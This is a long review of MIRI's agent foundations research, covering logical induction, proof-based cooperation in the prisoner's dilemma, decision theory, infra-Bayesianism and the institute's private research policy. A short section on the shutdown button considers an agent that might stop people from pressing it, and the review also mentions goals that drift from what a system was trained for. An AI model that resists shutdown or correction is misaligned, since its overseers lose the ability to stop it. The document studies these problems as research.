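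Logical inductors also come to assign high prices to limited statements that their axioms are consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no contradiction in Peano arithmetic has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n grows. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would do as well on that test. Unlike that program, a logical inductor also learns to identify inconsistent theories before anyone finds the contradictions, if a fast program can list the theories. The price of the general statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent never settles at $0 or $1, because the axioms can neither prove nor refute it.

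Finally, the method can make predictions about the physical world. If the language includes symbols for observations that the axioms don't constrain, the limiting prices predict sequences of those observations at least as well as Solomonoff's ideal predictor, up to a constant factor. On some sequences they do better by more than any constant factor. This goes some way toward joining reasoning about empirical facts with reasoning about mathematics, which the 2014 agenda had listed as separate problems.

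### Where the guarantees run out

Nearly all of these theorems describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if all its prices on day 23 were changed to zero. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

No program can compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. If one could, we could test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses any of its deadlines. The price of an unprovable sentence has a limit below $1, so it must miss the deadline for some margin. One of the two searches would therefore always finish, and the test would decide provability for every sentence, which no program can do. This applies to every logical inductor, not just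 the one in the paper.

The program is also far too slow to be practical. To check a single set of candidate prices, it considers every way of labeling the relevant sentences true or false. Fifty sentences allow about a million billion labelings, and the program may have to check an enormous number of candidates. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and refer to the method's "abysmal runtime". They couldn't give a single running time because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions.

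"Logical Induction" compares its result to Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run but which captures the idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones. Practical machine learning uses that idea constantly, and the researchers hoped logical induction would play the same role for mathematical reasoning. They sketched an experiment with a narrow subject, a collection of very fast traders and a standard approximation method for finding the prices. They wrote that it was "an empirical question" whether this would work, and they did not test it.

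Haim Gaifman had proposed one of the 17 properties, that a reasoner should become certain of a general claim as it sees instances covering every case. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit, so Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's property and kept computability and coherence.

Other gaps matter more for building an agent. A logical inductor can't focus on a particular question, so someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture has to wait while it assigns probabilities to everything. It finds new ideas only by going through all possible quick strategies, which has little to do with how Einstein arrived at general relativity. The criterion also doesn't cover how to use the probabilities to make decisions.

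For MIRI's purposes, the most serious gap is in reasoning about what would follow if something false were true. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of an unexpected kind. Once the theorem was proved in 1994, formal logic allowed any conclusion to follow from its being false. An agent that compares its options needs to work out what specifically would follow from actions it won't take, as the mathematician could in 1993.

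Logical induction solved the related problem of logical uncertainty but left the five-and-ten problem open. Its market prices do give conditional probabilities, but these are unreliable for actions the agent is nearly sure it won't take. The probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of "I take the ten" has fallen to 0.001. If the price of "I take the ten and get ten dollars" is 0.0009, taking the ten looks 90% likely to pay. If that price is 0.0002, the figure is 20%. These two possible prices differ by less than a tenth of a cent, and as prices shrink toward zero, traders have less and less to gain by correcting such a difference. Garrabrant and colleagues thought the conditional probabilities would often be reasonable while ψ was still far from being disproved, but they had no theorem showing this.

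### How it was found

Garrabrant tells the story in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, partly from memory. It begins in June 2013 with a blog post about combining different probabilities for the same event. He worked out a way to assign probabilities to sentences by repeatedly correcting sets of probabilities that should add up to one. That December he described it to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person from his local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem, and he had a better proposal.

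In April 2014 the two started a study group in Los Angeles, and sometime that year they gave up on Garrabrant's proposal. After visiting MIRI in August, Garrabrant set the group a new target, which he called the Benford test. Benford's law predicts that about 30% of the numbers in many large collections begin with a 1. He wanted a program that would assign a probability of about 30% to the sentence "this enormous number begins with a 1", and would do the equivalent for any sequence of sentences that looks random. Nothing passed for six months. In March 2015 he found a program that did, though he thought it ugly, and he became a MIRI contractor to write it up.

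He now had two methods that each did half of what he wanted. His own learned statistical patterns but might never settle on a probability for a given sentence. Demski's settled on coherent probabilities, but they weren't guaranteed to be sensible before then. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) ends with the question of whether one method could both learn statistical patterns and settle on coherent probabilities.

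The first attempt at a bridge was a condition called inductive coherence, which Garrabrant defined in July 2015 and wrote up with Fallenstein, Demski and Soares in *Inductive Coherence* (2016). It requires three things as the days go on:

- The probability of a contradiction approaches zero.
- If each sentence in an efficiently computable sequence implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence on day n converges.
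- If exactly one sentence in each of a series of triples is true, and a quick program can list the triples, their probabilities come to add up to 1.

A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method satisfies all three. The result still didn't cover the random-looking sequences that the Benford test was about.

Garrabrant joined MIRI full time in December 2015. In February 2016, walking to work, he saw that both goals were special cases of one requirement: no gambler who starts with finite wealth and sees the market's probabilities each day should be able to win an infinite amount. One kind of gambler beats any market that fails the Benford test, and another kind beats any market that isn't coherent in the limit. He told his colleagues, and Jessica Taylor pointed out that restricting the gamblers to continuous strategies would make it possible to find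 prices for the market. By the end of the day the two of them had shown that such a market exists and has both properties. The group spent the next six months tidying the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to publish it.

The key idea came two years and eight months after the first blog post, and the paper came out seven months later. Garrabrant was not on MIRI's staff for most of that time. The effort produced four papers in 2015 and 2016 with eleven authors between them, but by Garrabrant's account a handful of people supplied the decisive steps. The idea also had precedents. Garrabrant and colleagues name Dutch book arguments as a key inspiration and credit earlier work that used betting markets as learning algorithms. Statisticians had already used continuity in a similar way in defensive forecasting, a technique for choosing probabilities that a known betting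 strategy can't beat.

The episode shows that a few people working with pen and paper could make real progress on one of these problems. Most of the time went into finding the right requirement, and once Garrabrant had it, proving that a computer program could meet it took a day. The episode is weaker evidence about what limited MIRI's research in general. By Garrabrant's account, almost nobody besides him and Demski was pursuing this line, which suggests that too little work was part of the problem. But the central idea also came from one person, which is what one would expect if rare ability mattered most.

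### What others have done with it

The five authors presented a shorter version to a wider audience in 2017. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) claims only that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts. The logical induction result helped MIRI win a larger grant that year.

The researchers had expected other fields to find uses for logical induction. Economists and game theorists often assume that people know every consequence of what they know, and a logical inductor could replace that assumption in their models. The method can also work outside mathematics. For example, its basic sentences could describe the bits of a webcam image, and the traders would then look for patterns in the video.

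Later writers have valued logical induction mainly as a definition of ideal reasoning. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, which addresses the related problem of running bets that no event will ever settle, calls it "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, restates the criterion and suggests a use for it. A program that can't yet prove whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate could use a logical inductor's price for "it cooperates" as a measure of confidence while it looks for a proof. The suggestion takes up a single paragraph, and Levine doesn't explain how a program with a deadline could compute the price in time.

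## What else was achieved, and what is still unsolved?

Löb's theorem had caused MIRI two problems. It kept a parent agent from trusting its successor, and it led an agent that wanted money to take five dollars instead of ten. But at a workshop in April 2013, the researchers used the theorem to get two programs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Cooperation by proof

In this version of the game, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it moves. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. No opponent can exploit it, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects. But it also defects against a copy of itself that has one extra comment in the code.

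*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced comparing code with searching for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot either.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and let □ mean "Peano arithmetic proves".

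1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, and FairBot 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of B. This is plain from their code, so Peano arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. Suppose "A and B" has a proof. Then A and B each have one, and both programs find what they need. So Peano arithmetic proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
4. Each program eventually finds that proof, and both cooperate.

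Neither program has to go first. The proof doesn't rely on comparing their code, so it works for FairBots in different programming languages, and even for some that search for proofs in different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof to Vladimir Slepnev, who had written it up in an unpublished draft.

The theorem can also lead to mutual defection. FairBot's mirror image cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two of these programs defect against each other.

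FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues thought this was a mistake. They point out that someone with a cold feels no duty to spread it in return for the virus not mutating into something worse. Their PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot would defect against such a program, because FairBot defects only when no proof of cooperation exists, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that a statement has no proof within it.

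No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Weaker definitions of a best program also had problems, and the researchers left open whether any sensible one exists. They also had no answer for games with several good outcomes, where two cooperative programs still have to settle on one, or for three players dividing a prize.

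### How long a proof do they need?

The original FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch limited it to proofs of at most k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem that works with this limit. Roughly, suppose p(k) is a statement about the number k, and a proof system can show that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system can also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. This works because one general proof covers all the large values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits, so the resulting proof fits within the limit.

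If p(k) is the statement "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", it follows that they cooperate once k is large enough. Critch didn't work out how large k must be, and Levine lists the question as open. Without an answer, nobody can say whether the computation would fit on a real machine.

In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published a list of open problems about such programs, including what happens when the limited FairBot meets its mirror image. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) answers that question for a particular proof system. In that system, swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates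 with a defector, it must be the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in the proof language Lean, and showed that an example in the 2022 paper was wrong.

Other researchers have designed cooperating programs that don't rely on proofs. Caspar Oesterheld's programs simulate their opponents, and occasionally cooperate without simulating so that the chain of simulations ends. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote the programs, and populations of them reached approximate program equilibria, in which no player gains much by submitting different code. Barasz and colleagues had claimed only that this kind of cooperation was possible, since it depends on a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require impractically long computations.

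### Players who model each other

FairBot needs to predict only one move, but in a long game each player has to learn the other's strategy, which depends on what the other has learned about them. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who reason by Bayes' theorem end up close to an equilibrium if each gives some probability to the strategy the other is actually using. This condition, which they called a grain of truth, is hard to meet because the best response to a set of strategies is usually more complicated than anything in the set.

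For example, one set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma consists of those of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. This is no longer true if the set includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

The researchers' solution used an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proved that such devices can exist without contradiction. When asked whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes if the true probability is higher and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids a contradiction when a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then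 does the opposite of the answer. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used these oracles to build a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to mixtures of them. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but nobody can tell when the approximation has become good. The construction made some progress on the world-models problem that AIXI had left open.

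The 2016 paper didn't fully solve the original problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write that the earlier paper didn't state or prove the solution quite correctly, because it focused on players who choose partly at random to explore. Two of the 2016 authors, Leike and Taylor, helped supply the full solution. This solution still requires all the players to consult the same oracle, and real players would have no obvious way to come to share one.

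### A theorem prover that trusts itself

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked on the Löbian obstacle in software. They gave HOL4, a program that checks proofs, a rule for inferring a statement from the fact that it has a proof. Löb's theorem rules this out when the proof is in the same system that draws the conclusion, so they added the assumption that a very large infinite set exists. With this assumption, HOL4 can build a model of its ordinary logic and show that everything the logic proves is true in that model.

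So the stronger system is used to justify trust in the weaker one, and trust again runs out after a few generations. Fallenstein and Kumar could get further by assuming an infinite series of such sets, each larger than the last. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), they also met engineering difficulties that the theory had not led them to expect, mostly from the way HOL handles types. They planned to build toy agents inside the prover next.

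### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares published their main proposal in decision theory in 2017. Newcomb's problem shows what they wanted from it. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. It has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Causal reasoning leads to taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the closed box, but people who do so leave with $1,000.

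Under functional decision theory, you treat your choice as the output of a mathematical function and pick the output that would have the best results everywhere the function is computed. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor computed the same function to predict you, so you take only the closed box. The same reasoning leads a program to cooperate with its copy.

Functional decision theory has a large gap, which its inventors acknowledged. To apply it, you have to say what would happen if a function had a different output. This is the same difficulty that underlies the five-and-ten problem, and the theory depends on someone solving it.

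Philosophers also objected to the choices that functional decision theory leads to. Wolfgang Schwarz proposed a case in 2018 in which a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that children would make him miserable, but his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following it meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So under the theory he should have children, although he already exists and would lose nothing by refusing.

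William MacAskill gave a starker case in 2019. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to choose right, and she left a note saying so. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, even though you will die.

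Defenders reply that you should judge the policy. Someone disposed to take the left box almost never finds a bomb in it. Judged before the prediction, that disposition saves $100 at a risk of one in 10^24, which is a good trade for anyone who values their life at less than 10^26 dollars. MacAskill's example starts after that unlikely accident has happened. The critics answer that the person in the room knows it has happened. I don't think more examples will settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether rationality applies to single acts or to policies.

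MacAskill's other objection seems harder to answer. The theory depends on which function a physical system computes, and there may be no fact about which one it is. Two calculators that use the minus sign in opposite ways might compute the same function or different ones, depending on how people read the display. Soares and Fallenstein had run into this problem in 2014 when they asked what counts as a copy of a program.

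### A button that stays neutral

In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong published an analysis of the shutdown button. The most promising idea was to compensate the agent for being shut down. Say it expects 100 units of value if it keeps working and 10 if somebody presses the button. Its designers add 90 units to the second case, so it has no reason to press the button or to stop anyone else from pressing it.

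But indifference is weaker than what the researchers wanted. An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses its shutdown button has no reason to repair the button when it breaks, or to put one in the machines it builds. The researchers presented no design that met all their requirements.

### New ways to describe an agent

Later work tried to replace the basic picture of an agent connected to its environment by fixed inputs and outputs. In 2020 MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public research of the year.

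A Cartesian frame is a table. Its rows are things the agent could do, its columns are ways the rest of the world could be, and each cell holds the world that results. The same situation allows many tables. The agent can be a company in one table and a single employee in another, and the mathematics describes how the two tables are related. The frames provide a vocabulary for embedded agents but don't specify how an agent should learn or choose.

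Garrabrant followed them in 2021 with finite factored sets, a way to infer from statistics alone which of two things came first. Suppose X and Y are yes-or-no facts that tend to agree, and let Z be whether they do. If X is independent of Z but Y isn't, the simplest account is that X came first and Z determined whether Y matched it. The usual methods for inferring causes use only the variables they are given, so they can't determine the order from X and Y alone. In late 2024 Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and four others extended the theory to cases where one variable is an exact function of others. For example, an object's position in a picture is a function of the pixels.

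### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism deals with an agent whose world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything. Suppose an agent sees a stream of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits come from something it can't model, perhaps another agent. It still has to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, and those probabilities could be badly wrong.

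Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 1" is the set of all distributions in which that is true. To evaluate an action, the agent finds its expected payoff under each distribution in the set and takes the lowest. It then picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest:

best action = the a that maximizes min over P in the set of E_P[payoff of a]

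If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent can expect to do at least as well as this minimum. Economists had used the rule since the 1980s. Kosoy and Appel wanted a version for an agent that learns over time. The difficulty is how such an agent should update.

A game with an urn shows the problem. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one without looking. If it is yellow, you win a dollar. If it isn't, somebody tells you that, and you win a dollar if you correctly guess whether it is red or black.

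Before the draw, the best plan is to guess black, because you then win on black or yellow, which together make up 60 of the 90 balls whatever their proportion. If you plan to guess red, you might win on only 30. Then you learn that the ball isn't yellow. If you update each distribution in the usual way, black might have no chance of winning, because there may be no black balls, while red has at least a one-in-three chance. So you switch to red and abandon a plan you had good reason to make.

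Kosoy and Appel's agent avoids this by remembering what it would have won in the cases it has now ruled out. For each distribution, it keeps the original weights of the outcomes that are still possible, plus a constant for the expected winnings from the rest. If there are y yellow balls, guessing black is worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90, which is always 60/90. Guessing red is worth 30/90 + y/90, which could be as low as 30/90, so the agent sticks with black.

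The method also handles Newcomb's problem, with the help of a trick. The set contains one world where the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box and one where it expected the agent to take both. If the agent does something other than what was predicted, it gets an infinite reward, so a worst-case planner ignores that possibility. Taking only the closed box is then worth at least $1,000,000 and taking both at least $1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box. This reasoning doesn't require saying what would follow if a function had a different output.

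This pessimism can leave the agent with no basis for choosing. If the set includes a world where everything goes equally badly whatever the agent does, the worst case is the same for every action. Kosoy's later version for embedded agents can't treat any experience as worse than no experience at all. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on how much a learner of this kind loses while learning, but that is a long way from a practical agent.

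### What has changed since 2024

After MIRI closed the team, most of the work continued as smaller efforts. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski said he planned to keep studying when one intelligence can trust another, and asked readers to support him through Patreon. His 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport returned to that question.

Others have worked on whether two minds must share concepts, which bears on how to define diamond for a machine whose model of physics may change. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who were never on the MIRI team, found conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that can be translated into each other. Levine calls this result "a first answer". Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses the same question using probability.

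Taking a different approach to world models, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent which does well under many changes to its environment must behave as if it had an accurate causal model, and that an observer who knows the agent's goal can recover the model from its choices. As Levine notes, an observer who doesn't know the goal can't recover both from behavior alone, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same actions. This ambiguity makes it harder to learn an agent's values from its behavior.

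Nobody has published a full solution to any problem on the 2014 agenda. The clearest successes since the team closed are the repaired grain of truth theorem and the match between FairBot and its mirror image. Both settle narrower questions that came up during the research.

| Problem | Best result | Still open in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about a world that contains the agent | Reflective oracles; infra-Bayesianism | A learner that could run on a real computer; how agents come to share an oracle |
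| Keeping a goal fixed when the world model changes | Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for translating concepts | A general way to find "diamond" in a new model |
| Logical uncertainty | Logical induction | Guarantees by a known date; sensible reasoning from false statements |
| Decision theory | Functional decision theory; Löbian cooperation | What would follow from an action the agent won't take; a standard for the best program |
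| Trusting a smarter successor | Fallenstein and Kumar's prover; logical inductors' trust in their own later beliefs | Trust in a successor of equal or greater strength and a different design |
| Accepting correction | Indifference to the shutdown button | An agent that keeps the button working and passes it on |
| Learning human values | Proof that behavior alone doesn't reveal goals | Which further assumptions are both true and sufficient |

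### What insiders make of it

One MIRI employee, giving a personal view, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The employee said it "produced a ton of good research" and that many of its ideas have become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. Demski evidently thinks the work is worth continuing. He wrote in 2024 that confusion about concepts such as human values was still what held back AI safety.

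Slepnev, whose proof made FairBot work, is much less sure that any of it matters for safety. He calls agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but sees little connection between it and the AI that companies are now building. He says he loves doing it and has "a bit of allergy to overselling", and he leaves it to others to say whether it deserves money or prestige.

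## What happened to the private research, and why did MIRI's leaders lose hope?

While the agent foundations team was publishing much of this work, MIRI's leaders had their main hopes elsewhere. In 2017 they began a second line of research and kept nearly all of it private. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) says they would also keep working on agent foundations.

Both programs aimed at what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means getting to the point where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares illustrated this with infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today needn't be, because later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor worked out better concepts. The agent foundations team looked for better concepts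 mainly by proving theorems, while people on the new program also wrote software to test their ideas.

### An alternative to gradient descent

Engineers make nearly all of today's advanced AI by gradient descent. A program produces an answer, measures how wrong it is, and slightly adjusts a huge collection of internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the system works, but nobody chose its internal workings or can easily read them.

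Soares worried that a system produced this way might pursue something other than what its makers had selected it for. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but it produced people who use birth control. He thought such systems would remain too opaque to align even if they became much more reliable.

MIRI therefore wanted a new general method for finding good solutions, as widely applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the result. The method didn't have to be as fast or efficient. The researchers also hoped to find parts of thinking that a computer could carry out transparently, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. They planned computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tried to study that way. The program grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky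 and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner about three years earlier. Outsiders know little more than this about its content.

The program changed the kind of person MIRI wanted to hire. Until then, Soares wrote, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with an unusual sort of mathematician, but now it believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could help. It asked for people as capable as Google's best programmers, but didn't require a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning. Buck Shlegeris wrote in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that he did most of the technical interviewing while also working on the private research. Hires typically came through four-and-a-half-day workshops on AI risk, according to MIRI (2019). Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical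 logic, and the new recruits included Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

### Why nearly everything stayed private

MIRI called its policy "nondisclosed-by-default." Results stayed inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a particular safety benefit.

One reason was that a better understanding of how to direct AI might also help people build it sooner. MIRI thought a theory of alignment might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers to show how large the rounding error could be. This makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers any faster. If the theory were like that, it would be best to publish it widely. But it might instead be like probability theory, which can't identify a cat in a photograph but helped researchers develop the systems that can. Soares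 thought nobody could know in advance which one a new idea would resemble.

The policy was also supposed to help people think. Several researchers, including Soares, said they shied away from ideas whose risks they hadn't yet considered. They said they thought more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Privacy let them have an idea before considering its risks. It also saved them the time of explaining half-formed thoughts. Soares compared MIRI's current output to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which other physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

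He acknowledged that the policy would make recruiting and fundraising harder, and that the researchers would miss out on some useful outside criticism. MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruiting, but he expected it to bear the full loss of feedback. Fundraising problems soon appeared. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several donors either disagreed with the policy or felt they no longer had enough information to judge the institute's work.

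The best-known criticism from inside MIRI came from Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalled that managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to tell an executive about their projects instead, and the executive could put people with similar projects in touch. In *Occupational Infohazards*, published later that year, she added that the secrecy also hid the information people needed to judge whether it was necessary.

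Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but had misunderstood some of their conversations. Neither of his two examples concerned the secrecy. Taylor left before MIRI announced its policy in 2018, so her account covers only the policy's early form, and the rules may have loosened later.

The history of logical induction gives her complaint some support. Taylor supplied a crucial step on the same day that Garrabrant told his colleagues his idea. Under the rules she describes, he would have had to tell an executive, who would have had to realize that Taylor was the person to ask. But MIRI's researchers did say that they thought better in private. That is compatible with her complaint only if they kept their work from outsiders but not from each other.

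### From steady progress to failure

The first reports were hopeful. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described progress on the new program as "steady and significant", though much slower than the institute would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

A year later, Soares told MIRI's donors that progress had been slower than expected but that he still felt he was moving steadily forward. He said he and his colleagues would stare at a difficulty for hours, realize they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away less confused. Sometimes they noticed that a single tool, such as order theory (the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies), fitted three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed to have spent so much of the year clearing up his own thinking, but he expected more exciting results "reasonably soon".

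Soares wrote in December 2020 that MIRI's private research had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He listed three possible causes, but his more immediate reason for stopping was that the work was going too slowly, given how much time he thought remained and how hard he thought alignment was. MIRI reported that many of its people, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began exploring something new. The leaders didn't switch to another group's approach because they were just as pessimistic about most of those.

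Agent foundations research continued throughout, though it was no longer MIRI's largest program. Garrabrant, who led it, predicted how much progress MIRI would publish in each area in 2018 and then graded the result. On his scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest.

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| World models for embedded agents | 3 | 1 |
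| Trusting and directing other agents | 2 | 1 |
| Keeping an agent's parts from working against it | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

He hadn't expected much progress, and three of the five areas made even less than he expected. But MIRI warned that these grades were a poor guide to its overall progress, because more of the year's research, including agent foundations research, had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. In 2020 MIRI wrote that most of its other programs' work was private by default too. So from 2018 on, the published theorems show only the minimum that the theorists worked out.

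### How much can an outsider learn from a hidden failure?

MIRI's private research program left no published failures for others to learn from. When a mathematician publishes a failed attempt, other people can see where it broke down, and they may find a way past the difficulty or prove that there isn't one. A critic complained in *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* that for some areas of research, nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out.

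A researcher whose work MIRI funds argued that outsiders can judge an organization by what it publishes even if it also does private work, by treating the private work as a cost, like administration. That's reasonable advice for a donor choosing between charities, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the researchers were capable of, because it ignores unpublished discoveries.

MIRI may have an unpublished solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, in which Löb's theorem keeps an agent from trusting a successor that reasons as it does. In MIRI's 2018 announcement, Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution while working mainly on the new program, and he promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually". The paper doesn't seem to have come out. If the solution works, the public record is missing one of the best results by MIRI's theorists. Publishing it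 might also have let someone outside MIRI find a flaw, if there is one, and learn from it.

The failure of the program as a whole is weak evidence about what theorists can do on their own. MIRI was trying to replace the technique an entire industry depends on, and its leaders gave up after about three years. Such an attempt would probably have failed whichever of Soares's three explanations is right, and even with much better researchers. It also didn't test working on paper, because the researchers were writing and running code.

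The progress reports are more informative because they are dated. At the end of 2019, Soares felt he was becoming less confused every week and expected results before long, but by the end of 2020 he had given up. He may really have been becoming less confused, but the feeling was a poor guide to whether the project would succeed. This matters for agent foundations too, since people working on a question nobody can yet state precisely often have only that feeling to judge their progress by until they have a theorem they can check.

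### A small team under Soares

MIRI tried something similar on a smaller scale in 2022. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa began working with Soares as a loose mentor, and three others joined them over the following months. In the published conversation *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa said he was "pretty underwhelmed" by what they produced.

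The team began with what Soares calls the sharp left turn, the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly carry over to new situations while its good behavior doesn't. They ended up studying how an idealized agent thinks when it pursues a goal. Soares met with them about one week in six, for around four hours a day. In between, by Kwa's account, they picked up problems, found after a few days or months that they were intractable or irrelevant, and dropped them. Kwa felt they learned very little from these failed attempts.

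Soares looked for two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and another that it isn't, and then worked through examples and attempted proofs until the conflict went away. Kwa thought he could manage the second half of this method but never learned to do the first. He blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's eccentric methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Apart from Barnett, who had a master's degree in physics, nobody had more than a year and a half of research experience.

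Secrecy made the team's work harder. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought the ideas might help people build more capable AI, and he judged the team's chance of success too low to justify that risk. The members also hesitated to share their own work, because they would first have had to settle which parts came from him. Soares later said he had left those decisions to Hebbar's judgment, but that the rest of the team might not have heard this.

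Kwa has since estimated a risk of roughly 2% to 8% that Soares's way of thinking was useful for building AI and would spread to AI companies. He guessed there was a 15% chance that it was useful. If it was, he put the chance of it spreading at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if they talked to many people. While he was on the project, he would have put the combined risk about three times as high. He explained that for a team that was unlikely to succeed, even a 2% to 8% risk could make talking openly seem not worth it.

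Because the team kept quiet about its work, it was late to hear Shlegeris's criticisms of the project. Kwa said he would have quit earlier had he heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists for it to expect easy discoveries.

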